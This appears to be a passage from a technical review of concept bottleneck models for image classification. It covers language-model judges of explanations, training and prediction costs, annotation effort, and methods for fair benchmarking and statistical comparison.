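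For each pair of models, annotators saw the image, its true class, both predictions, and up to five concepts per model with their relative contributions. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, for 2,700 judgments in total. After the researchers merged the two kinds of tie, the results were:

| Agreement | Comparisons | Preference for one model | Tie |
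|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 283 (31.4%) | 239 | 44 |
| Two agree | 508 (56.4%) | 380 | 128 |
| None agree | 109 (12.1%) | – | – |

If three people chose at random among the first model, the second and a tie, they would all agree 11% of the time. The annotators clearly shared a loose standard. Most were undergraduate or graduate students, who could check whether a bird had a white throat but probably not whether this helps to distinguish the species from its relatives. Dermatologists or birders might rank the same explanations differently.

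### Multimodal models as judges

Collecting three human opinions for every new model would be slow, so Karadag and colleagues automated the scoring. Five small, openly available multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, act as judges: InternVL3.5-8B, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma 4. Each rates one explanation at a time from 1 to 9. The instructions cover the relevance and variety of the concepts, whether their weights are plausible, and whether they support the prediction.

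The five ratings for an image add up to between 5 and 45, and the benchmark rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40.

For example, ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32, so q = 27/40 = 0.675. A model's score on a dataset is its average q over the 100 images.

To check the judges, the researchers compared the ranking implied by these scores with the human preferences. Where people clearly preferred one model in every pair, the judges' ranking matched 70.7% of the preferences, against 50% for a random ranking. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect human preferences, but it has several weaknesses.

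The published percentages are consistent with 297 comparisons on 99 of the 300 images, so the result leaves out most of the hard cases. With human ties included, recovery was 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance. Recovery rose to 83.3% where annotators were unanimous, but the percentages for those cases appear to come from only about a dozen images.

The headline figure also overstates how much combining the judges helped. Single judges matched between 46% and 63% of the clear human preferences. Some scored below chance, probably because they often gave both explanations the same rating, which can never match a clear preference. Summing the five judges' ratings makes such ties rarer. With human ties included, the larger Qwen model alone scored 57.5%, slightly better than all five judges together.

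Karadag and colleagues selected this scoring method from 21 candidates using the same human labels on which they report its performance. Selecting a method this way inflates its reported performance, though probably not by much here, since adding the five ratings also gave 67.3% on both of the other rating scales they tried.

They had good reason to rate explanations one at a time. When they showed a judge two together, swapping the order changed which model it preferred in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Separate ratings remove this effect, but other choices still matter. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which also uses language models to judge explanations, notes that results depend on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

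### A ranking that departs from accuracy

Karadag and colleagues then scored two more models on CUB and ImageNet-100. CaBM classifies an image from a written caption, and V2C-CBM turns images into concept words. The explanation scores and the accuracies they list are:

| Model | CUB score | CUB accuracy | ImageNet-100 score | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Places365 score | Places365 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
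| CaBM | 0.709 | 76.9% | 0.737 | 75.1% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 | 75.8% | 0.553 | 73.2% | 0.582 | 41.9% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491 | 86.7% | 0.550 | 81.6% | 0.605 | 54.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.486 | 74.3% | 0.500 | 72.0% | 0.596 | 43.7% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 | 83.0% | 0.371 | 84.1% | – | – |

On ImageNet-100, V2C-CBM is the most accurate model but has the worst explanations by this measure. The rank correlation between explanation score and accuracy is −0.3 on ImageNet-100 and −0.1 on CUB. On Places365, the three models rank in the same order by score and by accuracy, but their scores, each the sum of five ratings, differ by less than one point, which is too little to rank the models using 100 images.

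The figures in the accuracy column may not be for the 100-class subset, because VLG-CBM's 73.15% is exactly what Srivastava and colleagues report for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The largest gaps involve CaBM, which comes first, and V2C-CBM, which comes last. The human study included neither, so nobody has checked whether the judges agree with people about their explanations. A caption describes what is in the picture, and judges may favour that whether or not the caption contains what separates one class from another. CaBM and CBM-Suite, the only models that come first on any dataset, share authors with the benchmark. The code and prompts are public, and an independent human study of all five models would settle the doubts about the judges and the shared authorship.

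### What a preference leaves out

An explanation can convince people without describing what the model computed. The judges see the image, the classes, the concept names and their weights, but not how the model computed the scores. Their instructions define "faithfulness" as whether the weights look plausible. A model that recognises a species and then lists its typical attributes would do well by this standard, even if it did not use those attributes in the image. The tests of reliance described earlier are needed to detect this. Karadag and colleagues themselves warn that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

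The display adds to the problem because the contributions shown to annotators and judges always add up to 1, no matter how much of the decision came from concepts outside the top five. For the label-free CBM, those hidden concepts can decide the label. Srivastava and colleagues excluded LaBo from their own preference study because its top five concepts usually accounted for less than 0.01% of the prediction. In that study, online annotators compared VLG-CBM's explanations with the label-free CBM's on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equally reasonable. The average rating was 3.33, slightly in VLG-CBM's favor.

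An experiment with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, shows what happens when preference is the only goal. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods and trained a network to predict the ratings. They then changed a heatmap method so that it chose regions by a mixture of two scores:

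λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × effect on the model's output.

With λ = 1, the method did not use the model, and the heatmaps highlighted regions that played no role and missed regions that did. But preference and faithfulness need not conflict. When the researchers picked the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was about the same as the average across all methods (0.063 compared with 0.058).

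The raters in this study also preferred heatmaps to CBM explanations on most questions, including how understandable and trustworthy they were. Heatmaps can't show which property of a region mattered, so this preference is a poor reason for someone who wants to correct a model to choose them over concepts.

Automated judges may be easier to persuade than people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which 14 judges rejected it by an average of 12.7 percentage points. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the five CBX-Bench judges, rejected 41.7% of wrong answers without an explanation and 10.4% with one. Judges also seem better at assessing how an explanation reads than how well it distinguishes one class from others. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*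 (2026), a model's ratings of concept explanations agreed closely with human ratings on conciseness (0.92 out of 1) and comprehensibility (0.90), but less on whether the explanation separated the class from others (0.64).

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

A more practical test is whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Bogani and colleagues found few such studies in their review of earlier work, which mostly measured whether people liked or understood explanations. Their own sparrow and phishing studies, with 705 participants in total, also included a group that could see the model's concepts but not edit them. They used only six concepts, partly because of the findings on long lists.

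In the sparrow study, this group reached 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label, but the difference could be due to chance. In the phishing study, people working alone classified 76% of emails correctly, those who saw only the label 81%, and both groups that saw concepts 83%. Most of this improvement came from seeing the model's label. The concepts helped when the model was wrong, as people who saw them without editing them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. A preference rating might miss this benefit, since an explanation can look worse when it exposes a mistake.

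Explanations can also make people agree with a model too readily. In the Blackjack study by Furby and colleagues, showing players the concepts increased their accuracy and their agreement with the model, while letting them edit the concepts significantly increased only their agreement. In Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, participants who made a diagnosis without editing any concepts agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues see this as too much trust, but participants may also have left the concepts unedited mainly when the model was right.

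Both teams tested standard CBMs and did not compare designs, so their results can't show whether people would make better decisions with a model that scores higher on CBX-Bench.

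## What does each design cost in time, memory and annotation?

Labelling concepts usually takes far more time than computation. Training a CEM on the bird photographs takes about an hour on older GPUs, whereas labelling every photograph for its 112 attributes would take a person hundreds of hours. Annotation and training are done once, but prediction and human correction take time for every new image, so which design takes the least time overall depends partly on how many images it will process.

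### Model size

Most of a model's parameters are in the backbone, which all designs can share. To count the rest, take a backbone that outputs 512 features, with 112 concepts, 200 species and vectors of length 16. Assume that every added layer is linear, with one constant per output. The counts are then:

| Part | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| From features to concepts | 512 × 112 + 112 = 57,456 | 112 × 2 × (512 × 16 + 16) = 1,838,592 |
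| Shared scoring function | – | 2 × 16 + 1 = 33 |
| Label predictor | 112 × 200 + 200 = 22,600 | 1,792 × 200 + 200 = 358,600 |
| Total | 80,056 | 2,197,225 |

Excluding the backbone, the CEM has 27 times as many parameters as the CBM. Including a ResNet-18 backbone, which has about 11.2 million parameters, the CEM has only 19% more.

These layers match the set-up in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), but other papers build the CEM differently. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first reduced the backbone's output to 16 numbers, so their CEM adds only about 0.43 million parameters to the backbone. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* lists 21,364,728 parameters for its CBM and 25,743,889 for its CEM. Subtracting a ResNet-34 backbone without its output layer leaves 80,056 for the CBM and 4,459,217 for the CEM. The CEM figure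 would result if the model kept the backbone's original 1,000-unit output layer and computed its vectors from it. The added layers of the CEMs in these three papers therefore differ in size by up to about tenfold, even though all three were tested on the same bird dataset.

The stochastic CBM grows faster than a CBM or CEM as concepts are added. A covariance matrix for k concepts has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 6,328 for 112 concepts. If one linear layer computes them for each image from 512 features, it needs 3.2 million parameters. Doubling the number of concepts would roughly quadruple the parameter count, but only double the size of a CBM's or CEM's layers.

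Parameter counts are a poor guide to speed. A ResNet-18 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its 11 million parameters require well over a billion multiplications. The CEM's added layers use each weight about once, so they require only roughly 2 million multiplications.

### Training time and memory

Kalampalikis and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of their models, averaging over 20 training steps after a short warm-up. The table gives each model's time as a multiple of a plain CBM's on the same hardware:

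| Model | Hardware | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with side-channel | GPU | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CREAM without side-channel | GPU | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CREAM | GPU | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| ACBM (autoregressive) | GPU | 5.3 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| SCBM (stochastic) | GPU | 27.5 | 28.0 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| C²BM | GPU | 12.2 | 15.1 | – | 2.8 |
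| CREAM | CPU | 5.4 | 6.6 | – | 2.0 |
| CGM, given graph | CPU | 8.5 | 8.5 | – | 2.2 |
| CGM, learned graph | CPU | 9.2 | 20.2 | – | 2.2 |

The ACBM is slow because it predicts concepts one after another. Its 112 small steps can't run in parallel, so it can't use a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once.

The SCBM predicts all its concepts together but then draws samples from their joint distribution and runs the label predictor on each. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which extends this design, uses 100 samples to approximate its training objectives.

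CREAM took about twice as long as a plain CBM on three of the four tasks, although its abstract describes it as adding no computational overhead. It uses neither sampling nor a chain of predictions. The extra time probably comes from wider layers and from multiplying the weights by tables of zeros and ones. Removing a connection this way doesn't save computation, because the model still multiplies by the zero.

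The CGM has to find loops in its graph and sort the variables so that parents come before children. The software for these steps does not run on a GPU, which helps explain why the CGM was too slow for CUB, even on a 96-core processor.

The multiples do not show how time grows with the number of concepts. The SCBM's multiple falls from 28 on FashionMNIST to 9 on CUB, although CUB has ten times as many concepts. This is probably because the multiples are relative to the plain CBM, which uses a tiny backbone on FashionMNIST and finishes almost at once, so any extra step produces a large multiple. On CUB and CelebA, every model spends more time on a larger shared backbone. The ACBM and SCBM have identical times on CelebA to three decimal places, with identical standard deviations and memory use, so one row may be a mistaken copy of the other.

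Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who designed the SCBM, say it keeps the efficiency of a CBM, which is hard to reconcile with a multiple of 9. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of CBM. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues timed training on CUB, a hard CBM took five times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as the reference model. Kalampalikis and colleagues used a soft CBM, which needs no sampling.

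Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the CEM took less than 10% more time per epoch than a CBM on large datasets, with no significant difference in the number of epochs needed. The preference optimization paper reports 1.40 minutes per epoch for the CEM and 1.13 for the CBM, a 24% increase. Its much larger CEM may explain some of the increase. Its ProbCBM took 2.31 minutes per epoch, about twice as long as the CBM.

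ProbCBM also becomes slower as concepts are added. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, it took 11 seconds per epoch on CelebA with 6 concepts, compared with 8 for the CEM, and 429 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts, compared with 32 for the CEM. The machines were shared with other users and the CIFAR-10 time varied by 156 seconds, but these factors are too small to explain a thirteenfold gap. ProbCBM draws 50 samples of every concept's vector, so on CUB, with vectors of length 32, it processes 179,200 numbers per image, while the CEM's label predictor takes 1,792 as input.

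Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. The maximum for a CEM on CUB was 300 in the 2022 paper, 200 in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* and 150 in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a difference as large as CREAM's slowdown. Tuning multiplies the total further, since the search ranges in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* allow 3 settings for a CBM, 6 for a CEM and 12 for a hybrid CBM. That paper's whole project, including failed ideas and tuning, took about 500 compute hours. Skirzyński and colleagues can train a model on their robots or Sudoku boards in minutes on one GPU, which makes ten repeated runs practical.

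When a language model supplies thousands of concepts, the label predictor can become the slow part of training. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 2 to 3 minutes to fit a sparse classifier on CIFAR-100, about 30 minutes on a large set of scene photographs and about 5 hours on ImageNet. A shorter concept list reduces training time. In *DCBM* (2024), one epoch on ImageNet took 16 seconds for DN-CBM and 9 seconds for the paper's own model, which has fewer concepts.

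The designs differ much less in memory use than in time. In most of the tests by Kalampalikis and colleagues, peak memory on a GPU (the most in use at any moment) was within 7% of the CBM's. The exceptions were the ACBM and SCBM on CUB, which used 1.25 and 1.30 times as much as the CBM, and the C²BM on CelebA, which used 1.94 times as much. A 4 GB GPU was enough to train a CBM or CREAM on CUB.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measured up to 1,139 times as much CPU memory for the CGM as for the CBM with a learned graph, and up to 41 times as much with a given one. They used tracemalloc, which tracks Python's own objects and generally misses the arrays in which PyTorch stores a network's numbers. The CBM's total was therefore probably far too low, and the CGM may need much less than a thousand times the CBM's memory overall.

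### Prediction time

Measured prediction times exist for the CEM. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* gives these averages for one CUB photograph:

| Model | Milliseconds per photograph |
|---|---|
| CBM | 1.386 |
| Hybrid CBM | 1.394 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 1.426 |
| CEM | 1.437 |
| ProbCBM | 5.687 |

The CEM is less than 4% slower than the CBM, despite having many times more parameters outside the backbone, because the backbone accounts for nearly all the computation in both. ProbCBM takes four times as long because of its sampling.

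Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the ACBM took 15 times as long as a hard CBM to make predictions but no more time to train. For each new image, it has to predict the concepts in sequence, because each prediction depends on the earlier ones. During training, the annotated values can be used in place of those earlier predictions, so the model doesn't have to work through the sequence.

There seems to be no published prediction time for the DCR. Barbiero and colleagues instead timed the extraction of a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change of concepts that would change the label. The DCR's design allows a rough estimate of its prediction speed. For each class, two small networks process every concept's vector, so 112 concepts and 200 species require 44,800 small evaluations per photograph. If each network has one hidden layer of 16 units, that adds about 12 million multiplications,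 roughly 34 times as many as the CEM's linear label predictor but only about 1% of the backbone's. A well-written DCR should therefore be nearly as fast as a CEM, but one that loops over classes could be much slower. On CUB, accuracy may be a bigger problem for the DCR than speed, since *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports a task accuracy of 19.8% for the DCR and 81.8% for the CEM.

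How much computation a VLM adds depends on when it runs. The label-free CBM and VLG-CBM need one only to prepare their training data, so their predictions take about as much computation as an ordinary CBM's. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly, so it must run CLIP's image network on every new photograph, but it can compute the text vectors once and store them. Comparing one image vector of 512 numbers with 2,950 stored concept vectors takes 1.5 million multiplications, far fewer than the image network needs.

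A VLM that answers questions in words needs much more computation. Asking about each of 112 attributes in CUB's 5,794 test photographs would take almost 650,000 questions. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gives timings from education, where a language model summarises what a student knows and predicts later answers from the summary. On one dataset, prediction alone took an average of 1,384 seconds, while conventional neural models took 149 seconds for training and prediction together. The two ran on different GPUs, so the ratio is approximate.

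### Annotation and correction

The number of labels needed is the number of images times the number of concepts. CUB's original 312 attributes required 3.7 million labels for 11,788 photographs, and the 112 attributes usually used would require 1.3 million. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took about two seconds per concept to check a list of eight. At that speed, 1.3 million labels would take over 730 hours. Labelling each species once would take only 22,400 labels, or about 12 hours, but those labels would not show which attributes are visible in a particular photograph. Expert labels are more expensive, and SkinCon contains 155,040 of them.

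Annotation takes less work when each question covers a group of mutually exclusive options. With 27 questions per image, such as "what colour is the tail?", an annotator would answer about 318,000 questions instead of 1.3 million, though each one takes longer.

A shorter concept list needs less annotation, and shortening it lowers task accuracy less for the CEM and the hybrid CBM than for the hard and soft CBMs. On CUB, CREAM stayed almost as accurate with 55% of the concepts removed. But as concepts are removed, its predictions rely more on the side-channel. When the side-channel was switched off in 10% of training steps, the concepts contributed less than half of CREAM's predictive power once about 40% of them were removed. When it was switched off in 80% of steps, they still contributed more than half with only a tenth of the concepts left.

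Generated concepts replace most human annotation with queries to a language model. Zhao and colleagues query GPT-4o twice per class, so CUB requires 400 queries regardless of the number of images. CLIP then labels the images. This takes far less work than human annotation, but the labels are less reliable.

Graph models need knowledge of how concepts relate to each other and to the classes. CREAM records these links for CUB in two tables, with 12,544 and 22,400 entries. Kalampalikis and colleagues filled them using a few general rules, such as linking all colours to each other and every concept to every species. Judging each link separately would require as many decisions from an expert as labelling the 200 species.

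Corrections take the user's time for as long as the model is in use. Checking eight concepts in one photograph takes about 17 seconds, some 12,000 times as long as the CEM's prediction. When a person will check every image, a design that needs fewer corrections saves far more time than one that computes faster. Grouping also helps here, as about 20 group corrections improved CREAM on CUB as much as almost 90 single ones.

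### Accuracy against cost

A more accurate model may be slower, and no formula determines how much time a point of accuracy is worth. A Pareto front narrows the choice without settling that trade-off. A model is on the front if every faster model is less accurate and every more accurate model is slower. Any model off the front is a poor choice by those two measures.

Among the models timed on a GPU on CelebA, four had a training time of 1.0 and similar task accuracy: the plain CBM (79.3%), the CBM with a side-channel (79.6%), CREAM without its side-channel (80.7%) and the full CREAM (80.9%). The C²BM and SCBM took much longer to train but were less accurate, at 76.2% and 76.6%. The ACBM had the highest accuracy, 81.4%, with a training time of 3.3.

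CREAM and the ACBM form the Pareto front for accuracy and time. CREAM is at least as fast as every other model and more accurate than all but the ACBM. The ACBM's place on the front is doubtful because its half-point accuracy lead over CREAM is within the noise and it takes more than three times as long.

The CGM with a learned graph has an accuracy of 81.7% and a time of 2.2. That time is relative to a CBM on a CPU, so the CGM shouldn't be plotted with the models timed on a GPU, where it would appear to beat the ACBM on both measures. CREAM's relative time, for example, rises from 1.0 on the GPU to 2.0 on the CPU. A separate CPU plot has the plain CBM at 1.0, CREAM at 2.0 and both CGMs at 2.2. The CBM, CREAM and the CGM with a learned graph are on that plot's Pareto front, and the CGM with a given graph is behind it by a margin too small to matter. On a CPU, a CGM therefore takes little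 more time than CREAM. Finding out whether this is also true on a GPU would require a comparison in seconds.

The front also depends on which accuracy matters. On CUB, the plain CBM and the CBM with a side-channel are the only models on the front for task accuracy, since the others are both slower and less accurate. For concept accuracy, all six models are on it:

| Model on CUB | Training time | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
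|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 1.0 | 73.8% | 80.9% |
| CBM with side-channel | 1.02 | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| CREAM without side-channel | 2.4 | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| CREAM | 2.5 | 72.9% | 86.8% |
| SCBM | 9.2 | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| ACBM | 14.1 | 67.0% | 94.2% |

Each design in the table takes more time than the one above it and gives better concepts. The design in the second row is enough for a user who only wants the species. A user who will read the attributes may find the ACBM worth fourteen times the training time, particularly as this is still much less than the time needed to label the birds.

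## How should a fair comparison be set up?

Two recent papers report almost the same task accuracy for a plain CBM on CUB, but very different concept accuracy. In the comparison by Kalampalikis and colleagues, species accuracy was 73.8% and attribute accuracy was 80.9%. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, they were 72.6% and 94.8%. This gap in concept accuracy is wider than the gap between the best and worst designs in the first paper, so differences between figures taken from the two papers would mostly reflect their set-ups.

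### Where the 14 points come from

| | Kalampalikis and colleagues | Saralajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | class-level | class-level |
| Backbone | ResNet-18, fine-tuned for 50 epochs, then frozen | ResNet-18, trained with the rest of the model |
| Weight on the concept loss | 1 | 3 |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| Concept accuracy | 80.9% | 94.8% |

Differences in labels do not explain the lower concept accuracy. The true-concept baseline of Kalampalikis and colleagues identified every test bird, which is possible with class-level labels but nowhere near possible with image-level ones. Saralajew and colleagues got a similar concept accuracy, 80.2%, when they trained the same CBM on image-level labels, but this is a coincidence.

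Weights on the concept loss are hard to compare because their meaning depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over concepts. With 112 concepts, a weight of 1 on the total equals a weight of 112 on the average. Kalampalikis and colleagues write their loss as a total, with a weight of 1. If their code does the same, that weight is 100 times the 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used in 2020, which should have made the concepts more accurate. If their code uses the average instead, the weight is equivalent to 0.009 (1/112) on the total, almost the same as in 2020, when the joint CBM got 96.9% of attributes right. Either way, the weight alone doesn't explain the 80.9%.

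Freezing the backbone doesn't explain the result by itself either, since the autoregressive model reached 94.2% on the same frozen features. The most likely cause is combining freezing with joint training. When the backbone is frozen, only the layers above it can adjust to reduce errors in label prediction. Training then pushes the concept scores to separate species better, which may make them track the attributes less well. The stochastic and autoregressive models pass on only zeros and ones, so their concepts can't adapt in this way as much.

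Adding a side-channel raised the plain CBM's concept accuracy by 1.9 points, which fits this explanation. Kalampalikis and colleagues think such gains occur because the model no longer has to trade concept accuracy for task accuracy. But the cause remains unclear from the papers. For their study of vector length, Saralajew and colleagues trained another standard CBM that got only 82.8% of attributes right, and they give few details of its training. A direct test would be to train the concept layer on the frozen features without any label loss. If concept accuracy rose above 90%, joint training would be the cause, and if it stayed near 81%, the cause would be the features or the layer itself.

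### What every model should share

A comparison of designs should hold the data and the backbone constant, because either can change the results more than the design does. The backbone's starting weights, image size and cropping should also match. Tapli and colleagues point out that studies of models built on VLMs usually try only a few backbones, mostly CLIP-based, without a systematic reason for the choice. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe their CUB backbone both as fine-tuned and as used without pretrained weights, so its starting weights are unclear. In the audit, the CBM and CEM trained on full photographs, while the models with local features trained on crops around the bird, so Saralajew and colleagues avoid comparing the size of blurring effects between the two groups.

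A fair comparison should also either freeze the backbone for every design or fine-tune it for every design. Freezing means repeated runs take less compute, and it gives every model the same features. Fine-tuning is closer to how people would normally train a single model, but it gives each design a different backbone. The choice may change the ranking, so it is worth running both on at least one dataset. The plain CBM had the lowest concept accuracy of the six models that Kalampalikis and colleagues ran on CUB, yet the fine-tuned CBM in the audit did slightly better than the best of those six.

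The concept list and the source of the labels should also be the same for every model. Knab and colleagues separate concept semantics (which concepts a model uses and what they mean) from concept grounding (how it detects them in the data). If a comparison changes both at once, readers can't tell which one affected the results.

If a dataset has both class-level labels and labels for individual images, the test should use both. The audit's CBM matched about 95% of the class-level labels, but only 81% of the labels annotators had recorded for individual photographs. Both figures describe the same predictions, so reporting the second requires no retraining.

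A test of concept corrections should use the same rule for every model design to choose which concepts to correct. Skirzyński and colleagues do this and vary only how a correction reaches the label. Kalampalikis and colleagues gave CREAM a small advantage by correcting only the concepts that feed directly into its label.

### Equal tuning

If one model is tuned more carefully than another, it can perform better even when their designs are identical. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, compared C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, with a version that differed only in tuning one setting, the minimum number of examples in a leaf. Across 14 datasets, the tuned version had a higher AUC on ten, a lower one on two and the same on two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant.

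Comparisons of concept-based models also have the problem of unequal tuning. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried dozens of settings for CREAM on CUB but ran the rival models with published settings that other researchers had chosen for other backbones.

Giving every design identical settings would also be unfair. A learning rate that suits a CBM may be wrong for a model that samples its concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues, for example, could not get the ECBM to work well, and the cause may have been either the design or the settings.

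It is better to tune each design separately within an equal budget, such as 20 trials on the same validation images. Researchers should state whether the budget counts trials or hours. The autoregressive model takes 14 times as long to train on CUB as the plain CBM, so it would complete only one trial in the time the CBM takes to complete 20. Equal budgets still favour designs with few settings, because 20 trials cover more of their options. This matters less, since anyone who adopts a complicated design has to search its settings too. A plot of the best validation result after each trial would show whether a design was still improving when its budget ran out.

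Tuning also needs a rule for picking the best loss weight, because the weight that gives the highest task accuracy may not give the highest concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest concept accuracy on validation images. Kalampalikis and colleagues ranked the candidates by each accuracy and averaged the two ranks.

Adding a poor candidate can change which candidate has the best average rank. Suppose one weight gives 75% task accuracy and 88% concept accuracy, and another gives 74% and 90%. Each ranks first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie. Adding a third weight that gives 74.5% and 80% pushes the second weight to third place on task accuracy, so the first weight wins.

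A simpler rule is to pick the setting with the highest task accuracy among those whose concept accuracy is within one point of the best. Researchers should choose this margin before training. They should also publish the search ranges and the chosen values so that readers can find inconsistencies. For example, the CREAM model for CelebA has a dropout rate of 0.1, which is not one of the three rates Kalampalikis and colleagues say they searched.

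### Baselines and controls

An accuracy figure means little without reference points:

| Reference point | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Black box with the same backbone and tuning budget | how much task accuracy the concepts cost |
| Label predictor trained on the true concepts | whether the model uses information from outside the concepts |
| Always giving each concept's most common value | whether the model detects concepts at all |
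| The same design with irrelevant concepts | whether the choice of concepts matters |

The third reference point puts the puzzling CBM in perspective, because its 80.9% is at most 5 points better than always answering "absent".

The true-concept baseline should include a nonlinear predictor. Saralajew and colleagues trained several predictors on CUB's image-level annotations, leaving out attributes that the annotator could not see. A linear predictor identified 32.5% of birds and a small neural network 37.5%. Using only the linear predictor would have set the baseline 5 points too low and made leakage seem larger than it was. On CelebA and the eight-concept FashionMNIST, Kalampalikis and colleagues found no significant gain from a nonlinear baseline, so a linear baseline is more trustworthy there.

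Tapli and colleagues want the control with irrelevant concepts to become standard for models that use generated concepts. A version for class-level annotations would give each species the attribute list of another, randomly chosen species. If a model still predicted both the species and the wrong attributes well, its accuracy on the correct attributes would be weak evidence that it detects them.

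### Repeated runs

Researchers should train each design several times with different random seeds. If the backbone is frozen, they should fine-tune it again for each seed, because otherwise the spread in results leaves out one of the main sources of variation. They should also report failed runs.

Papers on concept-based models use "±" for different quantities, so the number after it needs a definition. If five runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, a paper could report ±1.0 (one standard deviation), ±2.0 (two), ±0.4 (the standard error of the mean) or ±1.2 (a 95% confidence interval).

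With three runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The audit's CBM with image-level labels identified 58.2% of species with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so its interval runs from about 52% to 65%. Using the same seeds and data splits for every design makes comparisons more precise. Researchers can then subtract one design's accuracy from another's in each run and report the average difference with its spread.

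### Combining datasets

Averaging accuracy over datasets lets one dataset dominate. Among the four models ranked below, for example, the best and worst differ by 40 points on the eight-concept FashionMNIST but by less than 2 on the 11-concept version. Demšar instead recommends ranking the models on each dataset and averaging the ranks. The best model gets rank 1, and tied models each get the average of their ranks.

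For four of the models that Kalampalikis and colleagues tested, the ranks by task accuracy are:

| Model | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB | CelebA | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| CBM | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| SCBM | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| ACBM | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |

If all four were equally good, each average rank would be 2.5 apart from chance. The Friedman test checks whether the averages are further from this than chance would explain. For k models with average ranks R_j on N datasets, the statistic is

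χ²_F = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [Σ_j R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

The squared average ranks add up to 27.375, so χ²_F = 2.4 × (27.375 − 25) = 5.7. The usual approximation requires more than about ten datasets and five models, so a comparison this small requires exact tables. The 5% threshold in these tables is 7.8, so the test finds no significant difference among the four models.

When the Friedman test does find a difference, the Nemenyi test checks which pairs of models differ. Two average ranks must be at least a critical difference apart:

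CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

For four models at the 5% level, the tabulated value of q is 2.569. With four datasets, CD = 2.569 × √(20/24) = 2.35. The largest possible difference is 3, which occurs when one model ranks first and the other last on every dataset. Without ties, average ranks over four datasets move in steps of 0.25, so a pair must differ by at least 2.5 to be significant. The largest difference in the table is 1.75.

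The two versions of FashionMNIST share their images and labels, so they should count as one dataset. That leaves three datasets and raises the critical difference to 2.71, so two models would differ significantly only if one ranked first and the other last on all three.

More datasets would help by making smaller differences in average rank detectable. A difference of 1.75 would be significant with eight datasets, and a difference of 1 with 22. But even a larger collection can leave the result unclear. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The Friedman test found a difference, but at the 5% level the Nemenyi test did not show which versions differed.

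Researchers who only want to know whether new designs beat one existing model can use the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which makes fewer comparisons. For four models on four datasets, it lowers the critical difference to 2.19. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (2008) offers more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. But no procedure has much statistical power with only four datasets. Even with just two equally good models, one of them would win on all four by chance one time in eight.

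A typical paper with three or four datasets therefore can't show that its design is better in general, even if it is. Repeated runs can still establish a difference on one dataset, and this is often more useful for concept-based models because each dataset tests something different. For example, CREAM's average rank of 1.5 doesn't show that it beats the SCBM by 35 points when concepts are missing and by about 2 when they are complete.

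### Shared code

Running every design from one code library removes many accidental differences. The most relevant library is PyTorch Concepts (PyC), whose lead developers include designers of the CEM, the DCR and the C²BM. It provides layers, losses, metrics, datasets and ready-made models. A companion tool, Conceptarium, runs experiments from configuration files, so users don't need to write Python. Its documentation lists the CBM, the CEM, the CGM and a black box as models, with CUB and CelebA as built-in datasets.

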